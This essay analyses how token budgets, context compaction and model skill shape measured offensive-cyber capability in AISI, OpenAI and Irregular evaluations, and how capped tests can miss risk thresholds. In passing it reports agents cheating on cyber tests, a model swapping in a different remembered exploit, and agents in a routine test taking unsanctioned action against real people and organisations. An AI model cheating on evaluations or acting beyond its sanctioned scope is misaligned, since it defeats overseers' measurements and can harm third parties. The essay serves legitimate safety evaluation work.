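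The evidence that the newest models reason better comes mainly from how they solved Zero Energy. AISI says that both Astra models carried out original security research, forming and testing hypotheses and building or repairing their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before. The change of range may partly explain this, however. AISI planted the weaknesses in The Last Ones, so a model that knows standard techniques has little reason to do research there. Running GPT-6.2 Astra on The Last Ones, or examining what GPT-5.6 Sol tried on Zero Energy, would show how much of the behaviour is new to the models.

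The general reasoning that mathematics requires was not enough to complete Zero Energy. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, though OpenAI reports that it proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem about networks of points and lines. A proof doesn't require exploring an unfamiliar system through hundreds of commands, most of which reveal nothing useful, so the missing ability could be closer to persistence or planning than to reasoning power.

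GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 59 percent on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's multi-stage suite, compared with 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol in the same report. This gain is consistent with better planning, but the newer model also improved on FrontierCyber, which depends more on technical skill.

OpenAI's risk ratings also support the case that better models produced the gains. Under its safety framework, a model can reach the "Critical" level by devising and carrying out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High", and said during GPT-6 Astra's development that it could not rule out a Critical rating for that model. The criterion combines planning with technical skill, so the ratings don't measure the two separately either.

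Security knowledge is the hardest of the three to isolate. The models had no internet access on Zero Energy, so they had to rely on their training and what they could find on the network. To test whether GPT-5.6 Sol was missing facts, AISI could give it short notes, written by security experts, that explain the techniques the Astra models used but not where on the network they apply. If it then solved the range, it had lacked knowledge. If it still couldn't work out where to use the techniques, the problem was more likely planning or reasoning.

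Thesis9 describes Sol as the cheaper of OpenAI's two lines, so Astra may be larger as well as newer, and both differences may have contributed to the jump from no completions to eleven out of eleven. A larger model does more computation per token, so two models with equal token budgets can use very different amounts of computing power. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Sol. If AISI ran it on Zero Energy under the same conditions as GPT-5.6 Sol, the comparison would show how much OpenAI had improved its models within the cheaper line.

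## The case that budget and skill cannot be separated

AISI found that newer models gain more from larger token budgets than older models do. Dividing the credit between budget and model quality would only work if extra budget helped every model equally. On this view, making good use of 50 million tokens is itself a skill that varies between models.

Suppose a model's time horizon is H. If

H = (a number for the model) × (a number for the budget)

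then a larger budget multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor, and testers can divide the credit exactly on a logarithmic scale. If the factor depends on the model, there is an interaction, and each side's share depends on which change the tester counts first.

There is a plausible reason to expect budget and skill to interact. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models could solve more of AISI's narrow tasks in at least two of five attempts, with up to 50 million tokens, and that the gains came mainly on the harder tasks. Those are often the tasks that need the most tokens, so tests with a small budget would not show much of the newer models' advantage. However, AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 percent of tasks, depending on the suite.

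### Time horizons at two budgets

AISI has estimated 80 percent time horizons on its narrow tasks at budgets of 2.5 million and 50 million tokens. It gives approximate figures for one recent model and for the frontier, meaning the best models at the time:

| | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens | Gain from budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| One recent model | 40 minutes | 4 hours | 6-fold |
| Frontier | 2 hours | 14 hours | 7-fold |
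| Gain from model | 3-fold | 3.5-fold | 21-fold for both changes |

Suppose an agent starts with a horizon of 40 minutes. If the tester raises the budget and then switches to the frontier model, the budget multiplies the horizon by 6 and the model by 3.5. On a log scale, the budget's share of the gain is ln 6 / ln 21, or 59 percent. If the tester switches models first, the model multiplies the horizon by 3 and the budget by 7, so the budget's share is ln 7 / ln 21, or 64 percent. The order hardly matters, since the budget accounts for about three fifths of the gain either way.

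Measured in hours, the budget's share of the total gain of 13 hours 20 minutes depends heavily on whether the tester changes the budget or the model first. Changing the budget adds 3 hours 20 minutes (25 percent of the gain) if it comes first, but 12 hours (90 percent) if it comes after the model change. Changing only the model adds 1 hour 20 minutes. The two changes made separately therefore account for 4 hours 40 minutes, and the other 8 hours 40 minutes appear only when the tester changes both.

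Ratios suit a trend that grows exponentially, but hours matter more for judging whether an agent can carry out a particular attack. Only one of the four combinations in the table has a long enough horizon for a ten-hour task. Similarly, finishing The Last Ones took both a recent model and at least 30 million tokens.

### Weak points in the figures

The split between budget and skill describes one pair of models, a 20-fold increase in budget, and narrow tasks. We can't extend it to cyber ranges, and the figures are rough even for narrow tasks.

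AISI rounded these figures. If "40 minutes" could be anything from 35 to 45 minutes, and "4 hours" anything from 3.5 to 4.5 hours, the older model gained between 4.7-fold and 7.7-fold from a larger budget. With the same half-hour margin either way, the frontier gained between 5.4-fold and 9.7-fold. These ranges overlap, so the table alone doesn't show that the frontier gained proportionally more.

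The 14-hour figure is also an extrapolation, because the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours. AISI wrote in its earlier post on the pace of progress that success rates without the cap of 2.5 million tokens were too high for it to calculate horizons. It used a penalised fit, which limits extreme values, for the later estimates, so the result may depend partly on how strong AISI made the penalty.

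The 2-hour figure looks low, given that GPT-5.5 reliably solved five tasks of eight hours or more within the same budget. The model may have failed enough shorter tasks to lower its horizon, or the 2 hours may be a point on the fitted trend line rather than any one model's result. If the frontier horizon at the small budget were 8 hours, counting the model's contribution first would attribute only 18 percent of the gain to the budget.

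AISI doesn't name the 40-minute model. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* lists five models from the chart: GPT-5, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. AISI had earlier put Sonnet 4.5 at 16 minutes with the same budget. GPT-5 is older, and GPT-5.5 is probably too strong. Opus 4.5 is more likely than Opus 4.8, though the list may be incomplete. If the 40-minute model is Opus 4.8, the table may compare models of about the same age, and the threefold gain from the model would be weak evidence about progress over time.

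### The steeper trend at 50 million tokens

AISI found that the frontier trend for models released over the past year was about 60 percent steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. The Decoder reports doubling times of 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and 67 to 91 days at the smaller one.

That is an interaction even on a log scale, and a much stronger one than the table shows. With a trend 60 percent steeper, a threefold gain at the small budget should correspond to a gain of 3^1.6, or about 5.8-fold, at the large one, which would put the frontier horizon at around 23 hours instead of 14. Rounding might be just enough to explain the difference, or the 40-minute model may have been unusually good at using tokens for its age.

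The budget's share of the improvement depends heavily on which older model is the starting point. Extended backwards from 2 and 14 hours at the midpoints of The Decoder's doubling times, the two trend lines meet about ten months earlier, at a horizon of roughly nine minutes. Taken literally, this means a frontier model from that time would have gained nothing from the larger budget. With that model as the starting point, the budget's share on a log scale would be zero if counted first and 43 percent if counted second.

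The real curves probably don't meet this neatly, since older models also gained from extra budget in AISI's joint study with Irregular. But the clean split of three fifths and two fifths seems to hold only between models that are close together. Over a year of progress, the interaction between budget and skill is too large to ignore on either scale.

### When extra budget helps

Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, ran separate time-horizon tests in offensive security. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that with 2 million tokens, GPT-5.3-Codex and Opus 4.6 succeeded half the time on tasks of about three hours. According to a summary, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, rerunning the tasks GPT-5.3-Codex had failed with 10 million tokens instead raised its horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours.

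A 3.4-fold gain from five times the budget is large, but rerunning only the failures exaggerates it. A model that solves a task half the time would solve it 75 percent of the time if it could retry a failure once with the same budget.

Some models gain little from a larger token budget. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one anonymised model hit its token limit on about 81 percent of the Cybench tasks it failed, yet a substantially larger budget brought almost no improvement. Wang and colleagues point out that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80. An agent may therefore run out of tokens because it is making mistakes, so reaching the limit doesn't show that the limit caused the failure.

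The best case for treating budget and skill as separate comes from code-breaking. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026) gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 either 2 or 16 hours per task. In the harder of two tiers, the model solved 119 tasks with the shorter limit and 164 with the longer one. The paper concludes that the extra time let the model build and run its attacks but didn't give it new cryptanalytic ability. Many of the 386 tasks in that tier that it failed under both limits needed more computation than any practical budget would allow.

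That distinction is easier to make in cryptanalysis, where a model can have chosen an attack and lack only the hours to run it. During a network intrusion, the agent uses much of its budget working out the next step. The comparison also involved only one model, so it can't show whether an older model would have used the 16 hours as effectively.

### Staying power as a third factor

One possible reason some models make progress with extra tokens while others waste them is that they differ in their ability to keep a long run on course by using earlier findings and dropping leads that go nowhere. A model could be good at every step and still lack this ability. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents usually improved at first as their interaction history grew, then levelled off or got worse. The turning point depended on the model and the type of task. Some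 agents lost correct answers they had reached with a shorter history.

Irregular's two test suites offer a way to look for staying power in security work. Atomic Challenges test one skill at a time, and CyScenarioBench tests whole operations:

| Model | Average success on network Atomic Challenges | CyScenarioBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 79% | None solved |
| GPT-5.2-Thinking | 100% | One scenario solved |
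| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | None solved |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98% | 28% average; 7 of 11 solved at least once |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 59% average; 9 of 10 solved at least once |

Irregular calls the difference between GPT-5.2-Codex's two results a "composition gap" and attributes the failures to unreliable sequencing and adaptation rather than missing techniques. It found a milder version of the problem in later models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.4-Thinking Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a model that finds and chains vulnerabilities quickly but does worse when it has to stay coherent over a long sequence. Irregular made the same criticism of GPT-5.6 Sol.

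Long chains of steps fail more often even when each step is likely to succeed, so a gap between the two suites doesn't prove that a third factor exists. If each step of a scenario were as hard as a typical network challenge, a model that passed 98 percent of the challenges would finish 28 percent of 63-step scenarios. When Irregular retested GPT-5.6 Sol for a later comparison, the model scored 94 percent on the network challenges and 27 percent on the scenarios. At 94 percent per step, chaining alone could explain the scenario score if the scenarios were about 21 steps long.

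The gap between GPT-5.2-Thinking and GPT-6 Astra is harder to explain this way. Both scored 100 percent on the network challenges, yet GPT-5.2-Thinking solved one scenario and GPT-6 Astra solved nine. Something the network challenges don't measure must have made the difference. It could have been skill at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, where GPT-5.2-Thinking scored 80 percent and GPT-6 Astra 100. Skill at evading security tools doesn't explain the gap, since the models scored 53 and 52 percent on that. Their perfect scores on the network challenges also don't show that they would do equally well on harder steps. The ability to keep making progress over a long run is a good candidate, but these scores can't isolate its effect.

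### Two scenarios that failed for different reasons

GPT-5.3-Codex passed two scenarios in OpenAI's Cyber Range that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2-Codex had failed. OpenAI studied the runs and gives quite different explanations for the two passes.

In Binary Exploitation, the agent has to notice that a server is running a modified program, find a copy of the program, work out how it functions, and use what it has learned to take over the server. OpenAI found that earlier models could solve the scenario only if it told them the memory addresses that the exploit required. Those models could already carry out the rest of the attack, so GPT-5.3-Codex's ability to do this part without help is a clear gain in per-step skill.

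The Medium Command and Control scenario is technically simpler. "Command and control" is the channel an attacker uses to send instructions to a machine they have broken into. The agent must reach its target through an intermediate machine over an unreliable connection, then gain higher privileges on the target. OpenAI describes the route as relatively straightforward, but the agent has to keep guessing, waiting and checking which channels work. OpenAI considers GPT-5.3-Codex's success a sign of better control and recovery over long runs.

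The scenario combines two others, Basic Command and Control and Simple Privilege Escalation. The older models had passed both of those but failed the combination, which could reflect either trouble sustaining a longer task or low reliability on each part. One success in 16 trials counts as a pass, so a model that succeeded in 10 percent of trials at each part would usually pass each one. If the parts were independent, it would complete both in only 1 percent of trials, which gives it a 15 percent chance of passing the combination. The combined scenario also adds an unreliable connection, a difficulty that the other two don't have.

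A third scenario, Firewall Evasion, shows how budget and knowledge can substitute for each other. OpenAI designed it around a 2025 vulnerability and expected models to look it up online, but GPT-5.3-Codex had no web access and found the flaw by probing the service directly. A model that already knew about the vulnerability could have skipped much of that work. A model with too small a budget might have run out of tokens before finding it, and its failure would have looked like a lack of knowledge.

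### What studies of failed runs have found

Several studies from 2026 have tried to sort agents' failures into missing skills and lost track. The largest is by Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (penetration testing is authorised hacking to find weaknesses). Two researchers read the records of 200 failed attempts, 40 from each of five systems, and agreed on a cause for each:

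| Cause of failure | Group | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Missing tool or incorrect syntax | Missing skill | 26% |
| Misread output or missing knowledge | Missing skill | 16% |
| Forgot earlier findings | Lost track | 18% |
| Committed too early to one path | Lost track | 16% |
| Explored too much and never attacked | Lost track | 12% |
| Failed to connect the stages | Lost track | 12% |

The main cause of failure depended on the length of the attack. On web challenges that typically need one to three steps, 68 percent of failures came from missing skills. On a network of five machines where attacks take five to ten steps, 79 percent came from the agent losing track. This fits the idea that the ability to sustain a long attack matters more on ranges than on narrow tasks. Forgetting accounted for less than a third of the failures from losing track, so better compaction would address only part of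 the problem.

Deng and colleagues argue that agents lose track mainly because they can't judge how hard a task is, and that this weakness is largely the same whichever model they use. Their results only partly support the second claim. On the five-machine network, each of the five systems compromised one more machine with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o. GPT-6 Astra's results on CyScenarioBench are stronger evidence that newer models improve at long operations.

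In *Big Enough to Break Out*, Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of memory by giving two penetration-testing agents a store of notes on what each had already examined. Neither agent solved more targets with the notes. But the newer agent, which used Claude Opus 4.8, never repeated a search in the main tests, even without the notes, so it had no forgetting for the notes to prevent.

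The same researchers tried a longer target with Claude Opus 5 and no added notes. All three runs used up their limit of 60 decisions without taking over the machine. The agent never repeated a task, so it hadn't forgotten anything. It kept dividing the same two services into smaller and smaller investigations, and in two of the runs its final record contained no attempt to exploit anything. A tester who looked only at how the runs ended would have blamed the decision limit for the failures.

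An average run length below the limit doesn't rule out the budget as a cause of failure, because many runs may still have reached it. *Staying on the Attack Path* (2026) examined failures of an agent called VulnBot and found mistakes such as declaring success too early and missing clues in long outputs. The paper rules out the budget as a cause because failed runs averaged 32.8 rounds, below the limit of 40. But the average would also be 32.8 if 64 percent of the runs had hit the limit and the rest had stopped after 20 rounds.

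*MazeRunner* (2026) separates planning errors from forgotten clues and adds a class for agents that find a workable route and then abandon it, but these categories are hard to apply because many failures fit more than one. In one of Lovelace and colleagues' runs, an older agent found the address of a web page, mistook it for a location in memory, and spent the rest of the run in a debugger. That could count as missing knowledge, misread output or poor planning. An agent that can't do a step often repeats itself, so some failures that look like the agent losing track may come from a missing skill.

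### An experiment that would separate the factors

Testers could separate budget from skill much better by varying the factors together. McFadyen and colleagues came closest to doing this when they tested six models outside security, but they left compaction on in every run.

A version for network intrusion could use The Last Ones with an older model, such as Opus 4.6, and the newer version of Mythos Preview. Each model would run both with and without compaction, up to 100 million tokens. The capability curves from the four batches would give the results at smaller budgets, and a few extra runs with a real 10-million-token cap would check those results.

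Ten runs per batch would be too few to test for an interaction, because testers have to compare two differences, such as compaction's effect on the newer model minus its effect on the older one. With completion rates near 50 percent, the standard error of that comparison is 32 percentage points with ten runs per batch and 16 with 40. Even with 40 runs, testers would miss most interactions smaller than about 30 points. The number of steps completed would probably be a more sensitive measure.

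The experiment also needs a score for each step. Testers would start both models from prepared states and measure how often they complete the next step. They would then use the chain-and-retry model to predict how often each should finish the whole attack. Suppose the prediction was 72 percent for the older model and 92 percent for the newer one, but they finished only 10 and 85 percent of their runs. Spread over 32 steps, the shortfall would equal an extra 6 percent chance of failure at each step for the older model and about 0.25 percent for the newer one. That difference would measure staying power, provided the prepared states were as hard as the real ones.

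Different explanations predict different results:

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The newer model does better on single steps, and both finish as often as predicted | Per-step skill |
| Both fall short of the prediction without compaction but not with it | Memory |
| The two do equally well on single steps, but the older model falls far short even with compaction | Staying power |
| Both do equally well on single steps and gain equally from a larger budget | Budget, with little interaction |

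Real results would probably be a mixture. When the model, the budget and compaction all change, testers can count the gains in six different orders. They could reasonably divide the credit if the budget's share were similar in all six, but if it varied as widely as in the time-horizon example, where it was 25 or 90 percent, they would do better to publish the result for every combination.

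## What a test with a capped budget can show

Most agent tests still reduce a model's capability to a single number, as AISI notes in *More compute, more capability*, and that number depends on the budget the tester chose. A success shows that the budget was enough, but a failure could mean either that the model was unable to do the task or that the run ended too soon.

### What a cap cuts off

Long tasks suffer most from a cap because they tend to need the most tokens. Imagine an agent that would succeed in 90 percent of attempts at any task, however long, if it had unlimited tokens. It typically needs 20,000 tokens for each minute a skilled human would take, and about two thirds of its successful attempts use between half and twice the typical number. The table shows how often it would succeed:

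| Human time | Typical tokens | Cap of 2.5 million | Cap of 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 300,000 | 90% | 90% |
| 1 hour | 1.2 million | 77% | 90% |
| 4 hours | 4.8 million | 16% | 90% |
| 16 hours | 19.2 million | 0.1% | 82% |

The agent is equally good at tasks of every length, but its 80 percent time horizon would be about 54 minutes with a cap of 2.5 million tokens and about 18 hours with a cap of 50 million. Someone who saw only the results at the lower cap would conclude that the agent is bad at long tasks.

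If the agent's uncapped success rate rose from 90 to 95 percent, its horizon at 2.5 million tokens would rise only from 54 to 62 minutes. Halving the tokens it needs per task would double that horizon. Under a tight cap, a time horizon therefore mostly measures how much a model gets done per token. Real agents also become less reliable as tasks get longer, which may be why AISI's horizons rose only six- or sevenfold when the budget rose 20-fold.

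### When a capped score is a lower bound

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes all its capability tests as lower bounds, because longer runs, different prompts, further training or another scaffold might bring out more capability. In a longer run, the extra tokens can add successes but can't remove any, as long as the agent would behave the same way under the larger cap.

Testers could often publish an upper bound as well. Suppose an agent succeeds in three of ten runs, hits the cap in five and gives up in two. A larger cap would not have helped the two runs where it gave up, so with unlimited tokens these ten runs would have produced between three and eight successes. If no run had hit the cap, the two bounds would be equal, showing that the cap made no difference. The upper bound can be far too high, since a stuck agent will also run until the cap stops it.

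Chance can push a score above the model's true success rate. In July, AISI and CAISI (2026) published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. This shows that it can finish within the budget, but the 95 percent confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 0.3 to 45 percent, so the true rate could be lower than 10 percent.

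Cheating is a more serious problem. AISI reported in July 2026 finding cheating in all of its cyber capability tests. An agent that reaches the goal by a shortcut gets credit for a skill it may not have, and a longer run gives it more time to find a shortcut.

A model may also succeed because it remembers something from its training. ExploitBench is a public test in which agents try to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. On one task, GPT-6 Astra couldn't exploit the flaw it was given, so it recalled a different one and used that. OpenAI thinks this kind of familiarity may have inflated the model's 100 percent score. On another public test, ExploitGym, a success counts only if a separate AI judge confirms that the agent used the intended flaw.

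### How a cap changes rankings

Suppose model A solves 30 percent of tasks at 2 million tokens and gains two percentage points each time the budget doubles, while model B solves 20 percent and gains five. A leads until the budget reaches about 20 million tokens, after which B leads. If a tester publishes results at only one budget, the choice of budget determines which model ranks first.

AISI's six longest narrow tasks are a small real example. Mythos Preview led GPT-5.5 six to five with a cap of 2.5 million tokens, but the difference disappeared without the cap.

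A tighter cap can also widen a newer model's lead. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether agents can work out how compiled programs function, GPT-6 Astra solved 99.2 percent of tasks in at least one of four attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68.7 percent. GPT-6 Astra also used about a quarter as many output tokens. If OpenAI had limited both models to the number of tokens GPT-6 Astra used, GPT-5.6 Sol would probably have solved fewer tasks and fallen further behind. But on AISI's narrow tasks, newer models gained more from larger budgets, so a small cap made their lead look smaller.

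The same uncertainty affects estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. In July 2026, AISI compared the two groups on 70 narrow tasks, with five attempts at each and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. It concluded that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Applying that estimate to long attacks assumes that open and closed models that tie at 2.5 million tokens would also tie at 50 million. If open models gain less from longer runs, they are further behind on long attacks than the estimate suggests.

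### How a cap changes the apparent speed of progress

A fixed token cap can make progress look slower than it is. AISI found a faster rate of improvement with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million, and concluded that the measured doubling rate depends partly on the budget.

Testers who raise the cap as models improve make the opposite error and overstate progress. Suppose time horizons double every 4.7 months at a fixed budget, so they grow nearly sixfold in a year. If the tester also raises the budget 20-fold that year, and this multiplies horizons by another six, the measured horizon grows about 35-fold and appears to double every 2.3 months. Half of that growth, on a logarithmic scale, comes from the larger budget.

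### The case for a fixed cap

AISI has kept its limit of 2.5 million tokens per narrow task partly to avoid that error. It uses the same limit and the same simple scaffold for each model.

The cap also lets AISI measure a model's time horizon, the task length at which its success rate falls to 80 percent. Without the cap, failures were too rare for AISI to find that length. Capping the budget to make existing tasks harder is much quicker than designing longer tasks and paying experts to attempt them.

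This can work only for a while. Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks every time even with the cap, so AISI would soon need either longer tasks or a smaller budget. With a smaller budget, some attempts would fail again, but the results would be even less informative about long attacks.

Cost is a weaker argument for a cap this small. In its joint study with Irregular, AISI found that runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost around $10 on average and always less than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of 70 tasks would cost about $3,500 per model. Newer models may cost more, and rerunning every older model would multiply the total cost, but a government institute can afford to run these tests on a model it considers important.

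A limit on runtime or tokens also restricts how long a misbehaving agent can act. AISI disclosed in 2026 that agents in a routine cyber test had taken sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations. Secure isolation protects better than a small token budget, though, because an agent could do harm within its first few commands.

AISI could let new models run to 50 million tokens and record which attempts had succeeded by 2.5 million. The results at 2.5 million would be comparable with those of earlier models, provided that agents don't behave differently under a real cap. AISI would also learn how agents perform with larger budgets.

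### Reporting the whole curve

AISI recommends reporting capability curves, especially when performance may still be rising at the largest budget. It now tests frontier models at several budgets and reports, for each budget, the hardest tasks a model can solve (reach) and how consistently it solves them (reliability). When a model scores low, a curve that has flattened suggests that the model lacks the skill or that the scaffold is holding it back, while a curve that is still rising suggests that the tester stopped too early.

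A curve also stays useful for longer than a single score. If the price of tokens falls by 80%, an attacker can buy five times as many for the same money. A reader can find the result for that larger budget further along the published curve, whereas updating a single score would require a new test.

However, a curve shows results only up to the token cap. AISI cites MirrorCode, a test from the research group Epoch AI in which agents rebuild existing programs from scratch. On that test, a recent model used up to 1 billion tokens to make progress that earlier models could not. That is ten times the 100-million-token limit on The Last Ones, so the curve for The Last Ones could leave out a lot of further progress.

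Curves can also be hard to use in decisions. If a company is deciding whether a model needs stronger safeguards, and the curve crosses the relevant level at 40 million tokens, the company still has to judge whether that is a realistic budget for an attacker, which the test doesn't measure.

### Minimum informative budgets

AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" so that testers can know when a budget is large enough. Its approach is to check whether the difficulty of the tasks a model can solve has stopped rising with more compute. A tester might double the budget repeatedly until the model no longer solved any harder tasks, then use the smallest budget at which it had reached that level of difficulty.

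The main danger is a false plateau, in which results stop improving with budget only because of the choice of tasks. Mythos Preview solved AISI's longest narrow tasks within 2.5 million tokens, but no model has finished The Last Ones with less than 30 million. If those were the only tasks in a test, Mythos Preview's results would stop improving at 2.5 million tokens until the budget had grown twelvefold. A tester who stopped after doubling the budget once or twice would miss the later gain. To avoid this, the test needs tasks that require a wide range of compute, including some that no model has yet solved.

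Small samples can also produce false plateaus. If a larger budget would let the agent solve a hard task in 10 percent of attempts, the tester would need 29 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one success.

A scaffold without context compaction can also understate what a model can do. Results would stop improving with more tokens once the context window was full, and the tester would be measuring the scaffold's limit instead of the model's.

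A minimum budget would also soon be out of date. Before November 2025, extra tokens rarely changed results, so a modest budget was informative for most models. Testers would have to measure the minimum again for each new model, which would reduce the saving.

### Forecasting from cheaper runs

Testers could also stop early and estimate what a longer run would have achieved. AISI is developing methods for this, and in a joint study, AISI and Irregular suggest extending the observed curves. The simplest version uses the finding that success on AISI's narrow tasks rises by about the same number of points each time the budget doubles.

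Suppose a model succeeds in 15 percent of 350 attempts at 2.5 million tokens and in 25 percent of another 350 at 10 million. It has gained five percentage points each time the budget doubled, and 100 million tokens is another 3.3 doublings away, so the forecast is about 42 percent. But small errors in the two measurements grow when the tester extends the line. Even if the trend stays perfectly straight, the 95 percent interval runs from about 28 to 55 percent. That range might be narrow enough for planning a budget, but not for showing that a model is below a threshold of 40 percent.

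The trend may not stay straight, either. A success rate can't exceed 100 percent, so its rise must eventually slow. AISI also notes that METR's results suggest the gains at high budgets may not hold for all software tasks, so a trend from one kind of task may be misleading for another.

Forecasts are most likely to be wrong for long tasks that models rarely complete. Below 30 million tokens, every model's completion rate on The Last Ones was zero, and extending a straight line through those results gives zero at any budget. The average number of steps completed would be a better basis for a forecast because it rises at smaller budgets, but the forecast could still be wrong if the model can't do one of the later steps.

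Testers could save money more safely by varying the number of attempts. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that keeps a test running where the results are uncertain and stops it where they are precise or stable enough. The money saved could pay for longer attempts at the hardest tasks. But if testers used such a tool only on short attempts, repeated failures could look stable even when a longer attempt would have succeeded. A sensible compromise would be to forecast from short runs and check the forecast with full-length runs on a random sample of tasks.

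### What testers disclose

Readers can judge whether a cap mattered only if testers publish it. In March 2026, AISI and Irregular called for testers to publish token counts, turn limits, cost caps and time limits, and said that practice was still inconsistent.

The table lists the limits in recent security tests. "Not stated" means the tester's document gives no figure, while "unconfirmed" means the tester may have published one.

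| Test | Tokens or turns | Time | Attempts | Compaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: ExploitBench | Not stated | Not stated | 5 per flaw | Not stated |
| OpenAI: ExploitGym | Capped, size not stated | No cap | Not stated | Not stated |
| OpenAI: SRE-Bench | Not stated | Not stated | 1 and 4 | Not stated |
| OpenAI: attacks on a real browser and operating system | Not stated | No limit stated; successes took 12 to 29 hours | Not stated | Not stated |
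| Anthropic: Claude Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Google DeepMind | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| AISI: narrow tasks, July 2026 | 2.5 million tokens | Unconfirmed | 5 per task | Unconfirmed |
| AISI: Zero Energy | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | 12 for each Astra model | Unconfirmed |
| AISI and CAISI: Kimi K3 on The Last Ones | 100 million tokens | Not stated | 10 | Not stated |
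| AISI and CAISI: Kimi K3 on ExploitBench | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Irregular: all three suites with GPT-6 Astra | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

The OpenAI rows describe its tests of GPT-6 Astra. The limits in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, are unconfirmed.

Irregular's turn limit and compaction threshold were public for GPT-5.3-Codex, but neither Irregular's report on GPT-6 Astra nor OpenAI's card for that model gives them.

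Not reporting the token limit does little harm when a model gets everything right. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried, so a larger budget couldn't have raised its score. CAISI reports that Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and failed on all 41 tasks to reach the final stage, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. Without knowing the budget, readers can't tell whether Kimi K3 ran out of tokens.

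The number of attempts also affects the score. OpenAI combined the results of five attempts at each flaw and gave full credit if any reached the final stage. CAISI doesn't say how many attempts it allowed, so the two scores may not be comparable. Anthropic also reports ExploitBench results for Mythos 5.1, and comparing all three testers' scores requires knowing how each one ran the test.

Clock time can understate the allowance when several agents work in parallel. GPT-6 Astra took 29 hours to break into the browser, but OpenAI let it use up to 64 subagents, which are additional copies of the agent that work on parts of the task. If all 64 had worked the whole time, the attack would have taken about 1,900 agent-hours.

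### How a test can miss a risk threshold

In their joint study, AISI and Irregular warned that a rise from 5 percent at 2 million tokens to 30 percent at 50 million could take a model across a threshold that matters for risk. A company that tested only at 2 million tokens might release the model without the safeguards it needed.

Such a mistake could affect a rating like the one OpenAI gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI rates a model "High" for cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets. In November 2025, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal group that reviews the evidence, concluded that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did not meet the criteria. But it also recommended that OpenAI continue to make sure outside testers were drawing out its models' capabilities well enough.

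The group had reason to ask, because OpenAI had given the model up to ten context windows in its own tests, while Irregular had made little use of compaction. Irregular concluded that the model would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker, and its results did not suggest that the model could automate whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets. Both conclusions might have been right, but Irregular reached them with an agent that was less well equipped than OpenAI's.

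An outside test is supposed to catch the developer's mistakes, but a poorly equipped one tends to show that a model is safe whether or not it is. Suppose a model has a 30 percent chance of having High capability. If it does, a well-equipped test would detect it 90 percent of the time and a poorly equipped one 40 percent. If it doesn't, each test would raise a false alarm 5 percent of the time. A negative result would then lower the chance that the model is High to 4 percent with the well-equipped test, but only to 21 percent with the poorly equipped one.

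There is no sign that this produced a wrong rating for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, since OpenAI reached the same conclusion with better-equipped tests. However, one of OpenAI's main reasons for the rating was that the model wasn't consistent enough on CVE-Bench, and OpenAI credited compaction with raising the model's score on that benchmark. The evidence for the rating therefore depended partly on how long OpenAI let the model run, and OpenAI didn't publish results for runs longer than ten context windows.

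OpenAI handled GPT-6 Astra more cautiously. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out the higher "Critical" level, based on a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. It strengthened its internal safeguards and paused work that did not comply with them. The system card that confirmed the rating came out 27 days later. "Cannot rule out" is the right standard for a capped test, because failure under a cap is only weak evidence that a model lacks a capability.

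Applied too strictly, that standard would put every model in the highest category, since nobody can test an unlimited budget. A company could instead choose the largest budget a plausible attacker might use, test up to it, and set a lower alert level for tests with smaller budgets. In the example from AISI and Irregular, a threshold of 30 percent at 50 million tokens would correspond to an alert level of 5 percent at 2 million. The alert level should be lower still for a model whose curve might be steeper than those of its predecessors.

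### Revisiting a rating after release

A model's rating applies to the budgets and scaffolds that existed when the company tested it, but budgets can grow and scaffolds can improve while the model stays the same. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 tripled when OpenAI changed two settings. If a change like that had the same effect on a security test, any earlier rating would be out of date.

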